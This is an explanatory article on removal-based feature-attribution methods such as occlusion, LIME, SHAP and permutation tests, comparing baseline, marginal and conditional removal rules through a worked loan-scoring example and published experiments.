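# Removal-based explanations of model predictions: occlusion, anchors, LIME and SHAP

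## The idea of explaining a prediction by removing inputs

Removal-based explanations are methods for finding which parts of an input a machine-learning model's prediction depends on. An analyst removes parts of the input, or keeps some fixed and varies the others, and records how the output changes. These methods include occlusion, LIME and SHAP, as well as older statistical tools such as permutation tests. Most of them only require the analyst to run the model many times, so they can be used on a neural network too large to inspect by hand or a commercial system whose code is private.

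A trained model here is a function fitted to example data. Its output for a particular input is a prediction, which may be a class label, a probability, or a number such as a price. A feature is any part of the input that an analyst can remove or keep. It is a column in a table, a word or passage in a text, and usually a region in an image, since a single pixel means little by itself. A model f takes an input x = (x₁, …, x_d) with d features and returns the prediction f(x).

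A made-up lender's model will serve as the running example. It has three yes-or-no features, coded 1 for yes and 0 for no: a steady income (a), owning a home (b), and no missed payments (c). The model computes

score = 0.1 + 0.6 · max(a, b) + 0.2 · c

and the lender approves any application that scores 0.5 or more. The term max(a, b) is the larger of the two values, so it equals 1 as soon as the applicant has either a steady income or a home. One applicant has all three features. Her score is 0.1 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.9, and the lender approves her. (One can read the score as the model's estimate of the chance that she will repay.)

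A local explanation concerns one prediction, such as why this applicant scored 0.9, while a global explanation concerns the model's behaviour over a whole dataset, such as which columns the lender's model relies on across all applicants. The two can differ. Steady income matters a good deal to this model overall, because approval depends on it for anyone who rents. But this applicant owns her home, so losing her steady income would not change her score.

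### Running a model with an input missing

Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so we cannot simply leave one out and compare the predictions. The loan formula has no value until a, b and c all have values, and the first layer of a typical neural network takes a fixed number of inputs. If someone leaves a cell blank, the software either stops with an error or fills in a number, in which case the model still receives a value for that feature.

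So the analyst has to simulate the removal, and any convention for doing so is called a removal rule. *Removal-based explanations* (Covert and Lee, 2022), lecture slides from the University of Washington, lists several: replace the feature with a default value such as zero, replace it with random values, blur part of an image, use a model that accepts missing features, or train a separate model for each set of features.

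A model trained without the income column can run without it, but it is a different model from the lender's. Training might put more weight on home ownership, and the new model's output would then show how well the remaining columns can predict repayment, rather than what the lender's model does with its three inputs. The other rules keep the lender's model but give it an input that the applicant never submitted.

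### The three choices

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2021) observed in *Explaining by Removing* that many explanation methods, published separately and described in different terms, follow the same general procedure. They define removal-based explanations as those that quantify the impact of removing groups of features from a model. They specify each method by three choices, each corresponding to a mathematical object: how the method removes features, what model behaviour it examines, and how it summarises each feature's influence.

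The removal rule gives a subset function F, which takes an input x and a subset S of the full feature set D and returns a prediction. S contains the features that stay, and x_S denotes their values. The prediction must not depend on the values of the removed features, so F(x, S) = F(x′, S) whenever two inputs x and x′ agree on every feature in S. We can therefore write F(x, S) as F(x_S). If F also agrees with the original model f when no features are removed, so that F(x) = f(x) for every x, then F is a subset extension of f.

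In the loan example, suppose only c is kept. A second person who rents and earns irregularly, but has also never missed a payment, has the same c as the applicant, so F must return the same number for both. Replacing removed features with zeros meets this condition, since both cases become f(0, 0, 1) = 0.3. Covert and colleagues point out that blurring an image does not, because the blurred patch still depends on the pixels it supposedly removed. They say the way LIME draws replacement values for tables also fails, and conclude that neither approach fully removes a feature.

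The model behaviour gives a set function u, which assigns one real number u(S) to every subset S of the features. This is the number that the explanation is about. The simplest option is the prediction itself, u(S) = F(x_S). With zeros as stand-ins, the loan applicant's u has eight entries:

| Features kept | Input the model receives (a, b, c) | u(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0, 0) | 0.1 |
| a | (1, 0, 0) | 0.7 |
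| b | (0, 1, 0) | 0.7 |
| c | (0, 0, 1) | 0.3 |
| a, b | (1, 1, 0) | 0.7 |
| a, c | (1, 0, 1) | 0.9 |
| b, c | (0, 1, 1) | 0.9 |
| a, b, c | (1, 1, 1) | 0.9 |

Steady income and home ownership are interchangeable here, because swapping a for b in any row does not change u. Once one of them is present, adding the other does not change u either. The feature c adds 0.2 whatever other features the model receives.

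Other behaviours are possible, and Covert and colleagues find six in the literature. Several use a loss ℓ, a number that grows as a prediction gets worse, and negate it so that helpful features increase u.

| Model behaviour | u(S) | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | F(x_S) | one input |
| Prediction loss | −ℓ(F(x_S), y), where y is the true answer | one input |
| Prediction mean loss | the average of −ℓ(F(x_S), Y) over the answers Y that could have occurred for x | one input |
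| Dataset loss | the average of −ℓ(F(X_S), Y) over all inputs X and their answers Y | the whole dataset |
| Prediction loss against the output | −ℓ(F(x_S), F(x)) | one input |
| Dataset loss against the output | the average of −ℓ(F(X_S), F(X)) over all inputs X | the whole dataset |

One of the two dataset-wide behaviours measures how much the features help the model predict correctly, and the other measures how much they change its output, whether or not that output is correct. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (2024) makes the same distinction in a later framework, which has one setting for local explanations and two for global ones, called performance and sensitivity.

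Even with the same model and removal rule, the choice of behaviour to explain can reverse a feature's effect. Suppose the applicant later defaults, so the true answer is 0, and the loss is squared error. If u is the prediction, her three features together raise it from 0.1 to 0.9. If u is minus the loss, they lower it from −0.01 to −0.81, because they make a wrong prediction much worse. If u is instead the lender's decision, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, then u(S) is 1 for every subset S that contains a or b and 0 for the rest. The clean payment record, which contributed 0.2 when u was the prediction, then makes no difference.

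The summary technique condenses u into something a person can read, since u has 2^d entries, one for each subset of the features. That is 8 entries for the loan model, 4,096 for a table with 12 columns, and more than a million for an image cut into 20 regions. Formally, the technique is a mapping E that takes a set function as input. In feature attribution, E returns a score for each of the d features. In feature selection, E returns a subset of D containing the features it identifies as influential. Covert and colleagues describe eight techniques, five that produce scores and three that produce sets.

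One of the simplest techniques adds each feature to an empty input and takes the change as its score, u({i}) − u(∅), where ∅ is the empty set. For the loan applicant, this gives 0.6 to steady income, 0.6 to home ownership and 0.2 to the payment record. The scores add up to 1.4, although all three features together raise u by only 0.8, because steady income and home ownership overlap. Each technique handles this overlap differently.

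Set functions of this kind predate machine learning. Game theorists call them cooperative games, in which the features are players, a subset of features is a coalition, and u(S) is what the coalition earns. The Shapley value, on which SHAP is based, is a rule from 1953 for dividing these earnings among the players. According to *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024), one can write any removal-based attribution method as a weighted combination of the values of such a game, even if its inventors did not have game theory in mind. This makes the methods comparable, but it is not by itself a reason to prefer any set of weights.

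Covert and colleagues recommend the Shapley value because they think it gives the most complete summary of how a model works, though they grant that it is slow to compute and that users can find it hard to interpret. Two of the three, Lundberg and Lee, also invented SHAP, so a reader may want to judge the recommendation separately from the framework, which doesn't depend on it.

### Where the known methods fall

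The table shows how four methods combine these choices. Occlusion, which Zeiler and Fergus introduced for image networks in 2014, blanks out one region of the image at a time. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a simple additive model to the original model's outputs on many altered copies of the input. SHAP (from Shapley additive explanations) gives each feature its Shapley value. A permutation test, which dates to Breiman's 2001 work on random forests, shuffles one column of a dataset across its rows and measures how much accuracy the model loses. In the table, marginal removal means averaging the output over values of the removed features drawn independently of the kept ones, and conditional removal means averaging over values that are likely given the kept ones.

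| Method | Removal rule | Model behaviour | Summary technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | zeros | prediction | change in u when one feature goes |
| LIME, for images | chosen baseline values, such as grey | prediction | coefficients of an additive model |
| SHAP | marginal or conditional removal | prediction | Shapley values |
| Permutation tests | marginal removal | dataset loss | change in u when one feature goes |

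Occlusion is a local method for neural networks that process images, and permutation tests are a global method for forests of decision trees. Covert and Lee show that the two share a summary technique and differ only in the removal rule and the model behaviour they explain. Three other published methods each change one part of occlusion. PredDiff replaces the zeros with values that are plausible given the neighbouring pixels. CXPlain replaces the prediction with the prediction loss. RISE keeps both the zeros and the prediction, but averages the output over many random maskings in which a region stays visible.

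Covert and colleagues count 26 existing methods that fit the definition. (Their table has 29 rows because it includes minor variations that the count leaves out.) Anchors, which come from the same group that made LIME, are not on the list, and the 2021 paper does not discuss them. An anchor is a rule, such as "owns a home", that is enough to preserve the prediction nearly always, whatever values the other features take. The definition does not obviously exclude anchors. Finding one involves holding some features fixed, varying the rest and watching the output, and the result is a set of features, which feature selection allows for. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) still separates the two, describing the removal-based family in its survey of earlier work and then saying that rule-based local explanations "follow a different route".

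Because the three choices are independent, any removal rule can be combined with any behaviour and any summary. *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020), a shorter version of the same work, describes every empty cell in its grid of combinations as a viable new method. The experiments in the longer paper cover 80 combinations, 68 of them previously unpublished, on three datasets.

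Calling every combination of these choices "viable" is probably too generous, given their own results. On images of handwritten digits, they combined a close approximation of conditional removal with the technique of removing one feature at a time. Removing a single pixel hardly affected the model, and the resulting picture was mostly noise. They attribute this to the strong correlation between neighbouring pixels, which means the missing pixel can be inferred from those that remain. So although the choices are mathematically independent, making them one by one can produce an explanation of little use, even when each choice is defensible by itself.

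A list of attribution scores therefore means little unless the reader knows which choices produced it. This is the central message of the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), which proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting a study's assumptions. The survey sorts methods by five specifications instead of three, partly because it also covers methods that use gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the input. *GRANITE* (2026) stays closer to the original recipe. It has a masking step, a behaviour step that produces a set function, and an interaction step instead of a plain summary. The interaction step controls how far the joint effects of several features enter the result.

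### Mill's method of difference

The idea of removing something to see whether it matters is much older than machine learning. Covert and colleagues trace it to John Stuart Mill, whose five methods for inferring causes from observations include the method of difference. If two cases agree in every circumstance except one, and an outcome occurs in the first case but not in the second, then that circumstance is a cause of the outcome, or a necessary part of one.

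In everyday counterfactual thinking, people imagine changing some fact of a situation and consider what would have followed, such as whether a driver would have got home safely by another route. Psychologists call a counterfactual subtractive when it imagines an event away. Covert and colleagues argue that removal-based explanations do exactly this to the features of an input. They suggest that so many researchers arrived at the approach independently, most of them without thinking of psychology, because it comes naturally to people.

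Mill's method suits models unusually well. In history or medicine it is hard to find two cases that differ in only one respect, but anyone with access to a model can run it twice on inputs that differ in a single entry. However, this reveals only the causes of the model's output. If blanking out home ownership lowers a score, the score depends on home ownership. Experiments on the model cannot show whether buying a home makes anyone more likely to repay a loan.

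The method of difference also has a familiar weakness, which the loan example reproduces. The applicant's score stays at 0.9 if we remove her steady income, and also if we remove her home instead. By this method neither made a difference, yet removing both drops the score to 0.3 and the lender refuses her. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Two causes are present and either would have been enough, so a test that removes one at a time misses both. The solution is to remove groups of features as well as single ones. Some explanation methods remove only one feature at a time, some try many subsets and divide the credit, and some look for one set that is enough for the prediction. They will give different answers about a and b for this applicant, even though they all use the same eight numbers.

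Covert and colleagues distinguish removal-based explanations from a related style that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in 2017. In their proposal, people affected by an automated decision should receive a different kind of counterfactual, a small set of changes that would have altered the result. The loan applicant might be told, "We would have refused you if you had no steady income and did not own a home." This is easy to understand, and in this case it also shows the overlap between a and b in a single statement. But it leaves out the payment record, and describing what every feature does would take many such statements. Removal-based methods can condense many subtractions into one summary, which Covert and colleagues count as an advantage, but this applies only to methods that perform many subtractions and not to occlusion, which performs one per feature.

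Mill's principle doesn't specify how to subtract a fact while keeping the others, so Covert and colleagues turn to two findings about how people do it. In norm theory, which Kahneman and Miller proposed in 1986, people judge what is normal by recalling and imagining a range of cases, with some details fixed and others free to vary. That resembles averaging a model's output over many possible values of a removed feature. Kahneman and Tversky had earlier found that when people mentally undo an unhappy event, they prefer changes that replace something surprising with something more ordinary. Covert and colleagues read this as support for giving likely replacement values more weight than unlikely ones. The support is weak because both findings describe human habits of thought, which may not be a good guide to probing a neural network. Covert and colleagues themselves call their review of the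 psychology far from comprehensive.

The loan example has so far avoided the difficulty by setting removed inputs to zero. But the model also receives a zero in the home-ownership column when an applicant rents. The table of u therefore compares this applicant with a specific kind of person, a renter with an irregular income and a record of missed payments, rather than with an absence of information. A lender who compared her with the average applicant would need different numbers in the table.

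## Choosing what replaces a removed feature

To compare the possible stand-ins for a removed feature, the loan example needs some other people in it. Suppose the lender has records of twenty past applicants:

| | Income and home | Income only | Home only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No missed payments (c = 1) | 6 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Missed payments (c = 0) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

Of the 20 people, half have a steady income, half own a home, and half have never missed a payment. The three features tend to go together. Eight of the ten people with a clean payment record have a steady income or own a home, but only four of the other ten do.

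The applicant who has all three features scores 0.9. Suppose we remove her income and her home and keep only her payment record. In the formulas below, S̄ denotes the removed features, X is an applicant drawn at random from the records, and E is an average.

| Removal rule | F(x_S) | Her score with only c kept |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | f(x_S, 0) | 0.30 |
| Baseline values r, here the column averages | f(x_S, r) | 0.60 |
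| Product of marginals | E[f(x_S, X_S̄)], each removed feature drawn separately | 0.75 |
| Marginal removal | E[f(x_S, X_S̄)], removed features drawn together | 0.66 |
| Conditional removal | E[f(X) given X_S = x_S] | 0.78 |

Only the term max(a, b) differs between the rows. It is 0 with zeros and 0.5 with averages. If we draw income and home separately, at least one of them is present three times in four. If we copy both from the same random applicant, at least one is present for 12 people in 20. Conditional removal uses only applicants who share her clean record, and 8 in 10 of them have at least one. Removing both features therefore lowers the model's output for her by 0.60 with zeros and by 0.12 with conditional removal, although the model and the applicant are the same.

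*InstaSHAP* (2025) names baseline, marginal and conditional removal as the three most popular rules. Most other rules are variations on these or ways of estimating the conditional average.

### Baseline values and what they hide

A baseline value is a fixed replacement for a removed feature, such as the zeros used in occlusion or the grey used in LIME. For tables, *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) lists a column's mean and median as alternatives to zero. Baselines take little compute because the model runs only once for each subset of features, and it is easy to tell a user what the comparison was.

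Using the mean also has a theoretical justification, because Covert and colleagues note that it approximates conditional removal if the features are independent and the model is linear. Both assumptions fail for the lender. Even with independent columns, the average output would be 0.75, while the output at the average input is 0.60, because max(a, b) is not linear. The mean is also an odd input for a yes-or-no column such as home ownership, because it falls between the two possible values.

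The main weakness of a baseline is that any feature whose value equals it gets a contribution of zero, even if that value affects the prediction. Consider a second applicant who has a steady income and a home but has missed a payment, so that c = 0 and her score is 0.7. Replacing c with zero changes nothing, so her payment record contributes zero, even though it is the only reason she scored below 0.9. If c is instead replaced with the average of 0.5, her score becomes 0.8, and the payment record contributes −0.1.

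The same problem occurs with images. Covert and colleagues trained a network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits whose background pixels are zero, and explained its loss on a picture of a four. The gap at the top of the digit matters because closing it would make a nine. Most of the 25 methods they tried highlighted the gap, but using zeros as the baseline gave every empty pixel a score of exactly zero, since replacing a zero with a zero has no effect. A grey baseline would cause the same problem for pixels of that grey.

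This is a fault only if the user takes the baseline to mean "no information". In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) consider a sum of two features. They find it natural that a value equal to its average gets no credit, because it does not push the output away from the average output. The payment record in the loan example gets no credit under a baseline of zeros for a similar reason. The applicant is compared with someone who has also missed payments, so the record makes no difference.

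### Blurred and generated image patches

Meaningful Perturbations and Extremal Perturbations, two related methods, remove parts of an image by blurring them, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. Blurring removes fine detail such as fur or lettering without leaving the hard edges of a grey square, but broad colours and shapes survive. Covert and colleagues give the example of a mountain, which is large and smooth enough to remain visible after blurring. Two photographs that are identical outside the patch can therefore give different outputs after the patch is blurred, whereas the output of a subset function must not depend on the removed features. Minimal image representation instead extends the values of neighbouring pixels into the gap.

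A generative model can instead paint something plausible into the gap, using only the pixels that remain. The method FIDO-CA does this, with

F(x_S) = f(x_S, x̃_S̄), where x̃_S̄ is one sample from the generator given x_S.

If the generator is perfect, filling the gap with a generated patch is conditional removal with a single draw instead of an average. The method is attractive because the result looks like a photograph. According to Covert and colleagues, Agarwal and Nguyen used generated patches in occlusion, LIME and Meaningful Perturbations in 2019 and improved results on many metrics. But a good generator may restore what the analyst removed. If a dog's head is removed and the generator uses the visible body to fill in another head, the predicted probability of "dog" will hardly change, and the head will look unimportant.

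### Drawing replacement values for tables

For tables, the usual alternative to a fixed value is an average over many replacements. The crudest version draws each removed feature uniformly from its range, as IME, an early method based on Shapley values, did in 2010. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) also arrive at uniform averaging, by defining attributions for simple functions that equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside it, then extending them to more complex models. With two features, one natural choice of definition scores the first feature by holding it at its actual value and averaging the model's output uniformly over the other. Uniform averaging needs no data, but it treats every value as equally likely, so an income of ten million counts as much as an ordinary one.

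Marginal removal replaces the removed columns with values from the dataset. The analyst copies those columns from a random row, keeps the applicant's own values in the remaining columns, and runs the model. Averaging the outputs over many random rows gives F(x_S). The removed columns keep their relationships with each other, because they come from the same row, but lose their relationship with the kept columns. The product of marginals, which the Quantitative Input Influence method uses, draws each removed column from a different row and so breaks both kinds of relationship.

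Marginal removal is simple and works with any model and dataset. *Shapley Value Estimation for Multi-Site Data with Blockwise-Missing Features* (2026) adopts it and notes that the conditional alternative would require estimating high-dimensional distributions. But marginal removal creates unrealistic inputs. In a table with columns for age and years of employment, it can produce a twenty-year-old who has worked for thirty years, and the model's output for such a person may mean little.

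According to Covert and colleagues, when LIME removes a categorical feature from tabular data, it replaces the value with a draw from the categories other than the person's own. For a numerical column, it sorts the values into bins by default, picks a different bin, and draws a number from inside it. A yes-or-no feature has only one other value, so removing it means flipping it.

LIME's rule therefore doesn't fully remove a feature. If we keep only the payment record of the applicant with all three features, the rule changes her input to (0, 0, 1), which scores 0.3. For a renter with an irregular income and an equally clean record, it changes the input to (1, 1, 1), which scores 0.9. The kept value is the same in both cases but the scores differ, so we can still tell from the score what the removed values were. The rule measures the effect of having a different value, which is different from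 the effect of not knowing the value.

### Credit for a feature the model ignores

The longest-running argument about removal rules is between marginal and conditional removal. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two agree when features are independent and otherwise generally produce different Shapley values. A very small model shows what is at stake. It has two inputs, a and b, and simply outputs a. In the data b is always a copy of a, and each equals 1 half the time. For a person with a = b = 1, the two rules give:

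| Features kept | Marginal removal | Conditional removal |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| a | 1 | 1 |
| b | 0.5 | 1 |
| a, b | 1 | 1 |

Marginal and conditional removal differ in the row where only b is kept. Marginal removal draws the value of a from the whole population, so the output averages 0.5. Conditional removal draws it from people with b = 1, all of whom have a = 1.

The Shapley value averages a feature's contribution over the two possible orders of adding a and b. With marginal removal, a adds 0.5 in either order and b adds nothing, so the scores are 0.5 and 0. With conditional removal, whichever feature comes first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each scores 0.25, even though the model never uses b.

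Janzing and colleagues give this example as a reason to reject conditional removal. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional average in 2017, but it was difficult to compute, so they approximated it with the marginal average by assuming independent features. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal average was the right rule from the start. They wrote the paper partly to stop other researchers from trying to improve SHAP with better conditional estimates.

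Their argument separates a fact about a person from the number that someone enters into the program. In the world, income and home ownership influence each other and share common causes. Inside the computer, the inputs cause the output and that is all. If an analyst types b = 1 into the program, nobody's income changes as a result, so the other inputs should keep the distribution they had before. In the notation of causal inference, where do(·) means setting a variable by intervention rather than observing it, this gives

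E[output given do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_S̄)],

which is marginal removal. The derivation requires no knowledge of what causes what among the applicants, only that the inputs cause the output.

Shapley values must give zero to a feature that makes no difference to the set function u, but not to every feature that the model f does not use. Under conditional removal, keeping b raises u from 0.5 to 1, so b's nonzero value does not violate this rule.

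Researchers disagree about whether crediting b is a mistake. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls this the indirect influence debate: Merrick and Taly find such credit paradoxical, while Adler and colleagues find it useful. Suppose a lender's data includes ethnicity, which its model ignores, and postcode, which the model uses. If postcodes largely reveal ethnicity, conditional removal will give ethnicity some of the credit, while marginal removal will give it none. An auditor looking for discrimination would probably want to see that credit, though it wouldn't prove that the model uses ethnicity directly.

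### The consistency result

Covert and colleagues make a more formal case for conditional removal. They start by treating f(x) as an estimate of the outcome given everything about the applicant, such as her probability of repaying. They then treat F(x_S) as an estimate of the same outcome given only the features in S. Finally, they require all these estimates to obey the ordinary laws of probability, including Bayes' rule, for some distribution q of the inputs. Their Proposition 6, for classification models that estimate probabilities, and Proposition 7, for regression models that estimate averages, both state that exactly one subset extension of f meets this requirement:

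F(x_S) = E_q[f(x_S, X_S̄) given X_S = x_S].

If q is the real distribution of the data, this is conditional removal.

The twenty applicants have an average score of 0.56, and half of them have a steady income, so F's values for "steady income" and "no steady income" should average 0.56. Conditional removal meets this requirement with values of 0.84 and 0.28, but marginal removal does not, because its values of 0.80 and 0.50 average 0.65.

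Some of the other rules pass the test with an invented q. Replacing features with baseline values is consistent with a q in which everyone has those values, and sampling from the product of marginals is consistent with a q in which the features are independent. Marginal removal is consistent with the real data only if the features are independent there too. Passing the test doesn't show that f is accurate, since a bad model also has a consistent extension.

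The result follows from its assumptions, but Janzing and colleagues would not accept the second one. They read F(x_S) as the program's output when an analyst sets some of its inputs, not as a guess about repayment from partial information, and they see no reason why those outputs should follow the rules of probability. The two sides disagree about what F is supposed to represent rather than about the mathematics.

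Conditional and marginal removal both have drawbacks. If input b is a perfect copy of input a in the data, three models that output a, b, and the average of a and b will return the same number for every person. Conditional removal gives a and b scores of 0.25 each in all three models, so the scores don't show which input a model uses. Marginal removal gives a and b scores of 0.5 and 0 in the first model, 0 and 0.5 in the second, and 0.25 each in the third, which shows the inputs used but assigns different scores to models whose outputs are identical on the data.

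The marginal approach has to test combinations that never occur, such as a = 0 with b = 1, where training does not constrain the model's outputs. Suppose a model outputs 3 for that combination and a for all others. For the person with a = b = 1, the marginal Shapley values are then −0.25 for a and 0.75 for b. Most users would find these scores baffling, because the model still returns a for every real person.

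*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) concludes that neither marginal nor conditional removal is right in general. Marginal removal suits an explanation that is true to the model, and conditional removal suits one that is true to the data. The loan applicant who wants a better score needs the first kind, because changing a column that the model ignores won't help her. A scientist who uses a model to learn about a disease may need the second kind. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) describes a case where conditional scores identified more of the variables that really mattered in gene expression data from patients with a blood cancer.

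A breast cancer experiment by Covert and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They ranked 100 genes by how much each helped a model identify tumour subtypes, then trained new models on only the top-ranked genes. A ranking that combined Shapley values with an approximation of conditional removal worked best, and rankings that used uniform replacement were consistently poor.

Asking whether an explanation should be "true to the model or true to the data" is a sensible way to choose, but the choice is less clear-cut than it sounds. An explanation that is true to the model has to reflect everything the model does, including what it does with impossible applicants. Nobody knows exactly the conditional distribution needed to be true to the data.

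### Estimating the conditional average

For the twenty applicants, conditional removal meant picking out the ten rows with c = 1. With a dozen columns, or with continuous values such as income, there may be no matching row. Analysts can loosen the match and use similar rows, or assume that the data follow a convenient distribution, such as a multivariate normal. TreeSHAP uses a shortcut for decision trees. When the tree splits on a removed feature, TreeSHAP follows both branches and weights each by the share of the data that went that way. Covert and colleagues call this a rough approximation and find that it is not consistent with any distribution of inputs.

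Another approach skips the distribution and learns F directly. The analyst takes training inputs, hides random subsets of features, and trains a second model, called a surrogate, to reproduce the original model's full output from what is left. Formally, the surrogate minimises

E_X E_S [ℓ(F(X_S), f(X))],

where ℓ is a loss such as squared error. The number with the smallest expected squared error is the average, so the best possible surrogate returns exactly the conditional average. It replaces a huge number of distributions with one model, and one run per subset is then enough.

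A developer who is still building the model can train it to handle missing features by hiding random features during training and using the true outcome Y as the target instead of f(X). Zero can then mark a feature as missing, whereas a model trained without gaps would process it as an actual value. Covert and colleagues prove that the best possible model of this kind also performs conditional removal, provided the choice of hidden features is independent of the data. L2X and INVASE break this condition because they choose which features to hide based on the input, so the pattern of hidden features can itself reveal information about the input.

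The last option is to train a separate model for every subset, F(x_S) = f_S(x_S). Each model's task is easy, and if all the models are optimal, the result is again conditional removal. But 12 features require 4,096 models, and models trained on the true outcome do not explain the lender's model. An analyst can avoid the second problem by training each model to predict f(x) instead.

Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, tried to reduce the computation that the separate-model approach needs. They used TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on more than 100 million synthetic tables. It takes a new dataset as context and makes predictions immediately, so it doesn't need retraining for each subset. They compared it with earlier methods on five real datasets, using the squared gap between the model's full prediction and F(x_S), averaged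 over people and subsets. Lower is better, but even a perfect estimate would not reach zero, because the missing features contain information.

| Dataset | Features | Average correlation between numerical columns | Marginal removal | Best conditional estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, numerical columns | 7 | 0.89 | 8.679 | 1.135 (TabPFN) |
| Abalone, all columns | 8 | 0.89 | 9.144 | 1.142 (TabPFN) |
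| Diabetes | 10 | 0.35 | 0.196 | 0.125 (TabPFN) |
| Wine | 11 | 0.20 | 0.145 | 0.071 (random forests) |
| Adult | 14 | 0.06 | 0.041 | 0.026 (boosted trees) |

The table shows how far apart the two rules can be. The gap is very large for abalone, where most columns are measurements of the same shellfish and rise and fall together. The conditional average minimises this measure by definition, so the gap isn't evidence that marginal removal is wrong.

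TabPFN did best when the model being explained was smooth. On the wine and Adult data, where that model was made of decision trees, tree-based estimators did better. TabPFN took about 4 minutes on the full abalone data, compared with roughly 12 hours for the previous best method, and three days on Adult, compared with 35. Olsen and Christensen caution that these times aren't strictly comparable, because TabPFN ran on a graphics processor and the older methods ran on ordinary processors.

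They also tried marking the removed columns as missing, since TabPFN accepts missing values, but this worked poorly. On the smaller abalone dataset, one version's score worsened from 1.137 with separate fitting to 6.501. They suspect that TabPFN was trained on few tables with whole columns missing. Evidently, a model that accepts missing values hasn't always learned how to interpret them.

*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that existing software for conditional scores does not provide confidence intervals with established coverage. The paper develops such intervals for feature importance across a whole dataset.

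*Fast approximate estimation of conditional Shapley values when using a linear explainer* (2025) notes that the very popular *shap* package mainly estimates marginal values, although Olsen and Christensen call the conditional version standard. Someone who reports "SHAP values" without further detail has therefore most likely used marginal removal. Another package, *shapr*, estimates conditional values but can be slower.

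### How much the rules differed on census data

Covert and colleagues compared six removal rules on a model that predicted from 12 features in census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They combined each rule with five summary techniques and applied the resulting 30 explanation methods to 256 people. They then measured the average distance between scores from methods that used the same summary technique but different removal rules.

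Baseline values (the mean for numerical columns and the most common value for categories) and uniform replacement gave distinct scores, while the other four rules gave fairly similar ones. Marginal removal and the product of marginals gave almost identical scores. The researchers trained a separate model for every subset of features as their best available approximation of true conditional removal. The surrogate came closest to these models on average, but it occasionally made large errors for individual people.

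The agreement between marginal and conditional removal on the census data doesn't show that they usually agree. Covert and colleagues suggest that the features in this dataset may not depend on each other much, or that their model doesn't capture the dependence. The first explanation fits the table above, since Adult is another name for the census-income data and its numerical columns have an average correlation of only 0.06. The two rules should differ much more on data like the abalone measurements. More generally, the census results show that a baseline can give unusual results even when the choice between the other rules hardly matters.

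### Matching the rule to the question

| What the user wants to know | Suitable rule | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Why does this case differ from one particular alternative? | Baseline values taken from that alternative | Features that match the alternative score zero |
| Which inputs does the program use to reach its output? | Marginal removal | The model also runs on unrealistic inputs |
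| What does each feature reveal about the prediction, directly or through other features? | Conditional removal, usually with a surrogate | Ignored features can receive credit |
| How well could we predict the outcome without this column? | Separate models trained on the outcome | The answer does not describe the existing model |
| What will the model do when values are missing in actual use? | Random gaps during training | The gaps must not depend on the data |
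| Which region of a photograph matters? | Generated patches, or several different baselines | A generator can restore the removed object, and a baseline can hide regions of its own colour |

Computing both marginal and conditional scores is worthwhile when the choice between them is unclear and resources allow. In the copied-feature example, b scores 0 under marginal removal and 0.25 under conditional removal. Either score alone could mislead, but together they suggest that the model ignores b and that b still carries information about the output.

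## Occlusion: removing one part or one region

With a removal rule in hand, the simplest thing an analyst can do is remove one part of the input at a time and see how far the output falls. Occlusion does this for images. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to know whether an image classifier recognises the object in a photograph or only guesses from the surroundings, as a network might if it labelled any stretch of open water "boat". Their method has four steps:

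1. Run the network on the whole image and note the probability of the correct class.
2. Cover a square in one corner with grey and run the network again.
3. Move the square a fixed distance and repeat, row by row, until it has passed over the whole image.
4. Draw a map with one point for each position of the square, coloured by the probability of the correct class at that position.

The low points on the map are the places where the square did the most damage. (This network subtracts the average training image from every input, so a grey square reaches it as values near zero, which is why the earlier table lists zeros as occlusion's stand-in.)

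Zeiler and Fergus show maps for three photographs. One is of a Pomeranian with a tennis ball. The probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square hid the dog's face. They also recorded the most probable label at each position of the square, and this label changed to "tennis ball" when the face was hidden and the ball was visible. On a photograph of a car, the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel, although the most active group of units in a late layer responded to the lettering on the car. In the third photograph, the most active group responded to faces, while the prediction depended on the dog. So part of an image can strongly activate units in the network without having much effect on the prediction.

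They conclude that the network does locate objects. Three pictures are enough to show that it can, but not how often it does.

In another test, Zeiler and Fergus used five photographs of dogs facing the camera. They covered the same part of each face, such as the left eye, noted which internal features rose and which fell, and measured how much this pattern differed between photographs. In the fifth layer, the difference was 0.067 for the right eye, 0.069 for the left eye and 0.079 for the nose, compared with 0.107 for randomly chosen parts. The network therefore seems to treat one dog's eye much like another's, though nobody had programmed it to match them. By the seventh layer, the differences were nearly the same, at about 0.069 for the eyes and nose and 0.073 for random parts. Zeiler and Fergus left this test out of the version they published in 2014.

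### Patch size, stride and output

As an attribution score, occlusion is the drop in u when one feature goes and all the others stay:

aᵢ = u(D) − u(D without i)

This is also called a leave-one-out score. It takes d + 1 model runs, one for the full input and one with each of the d features removed, so it needs less computation than most summaries in the framework of Covert and colleagues. Most of the others need exponentially many runs unless the analyst uses an approximation.

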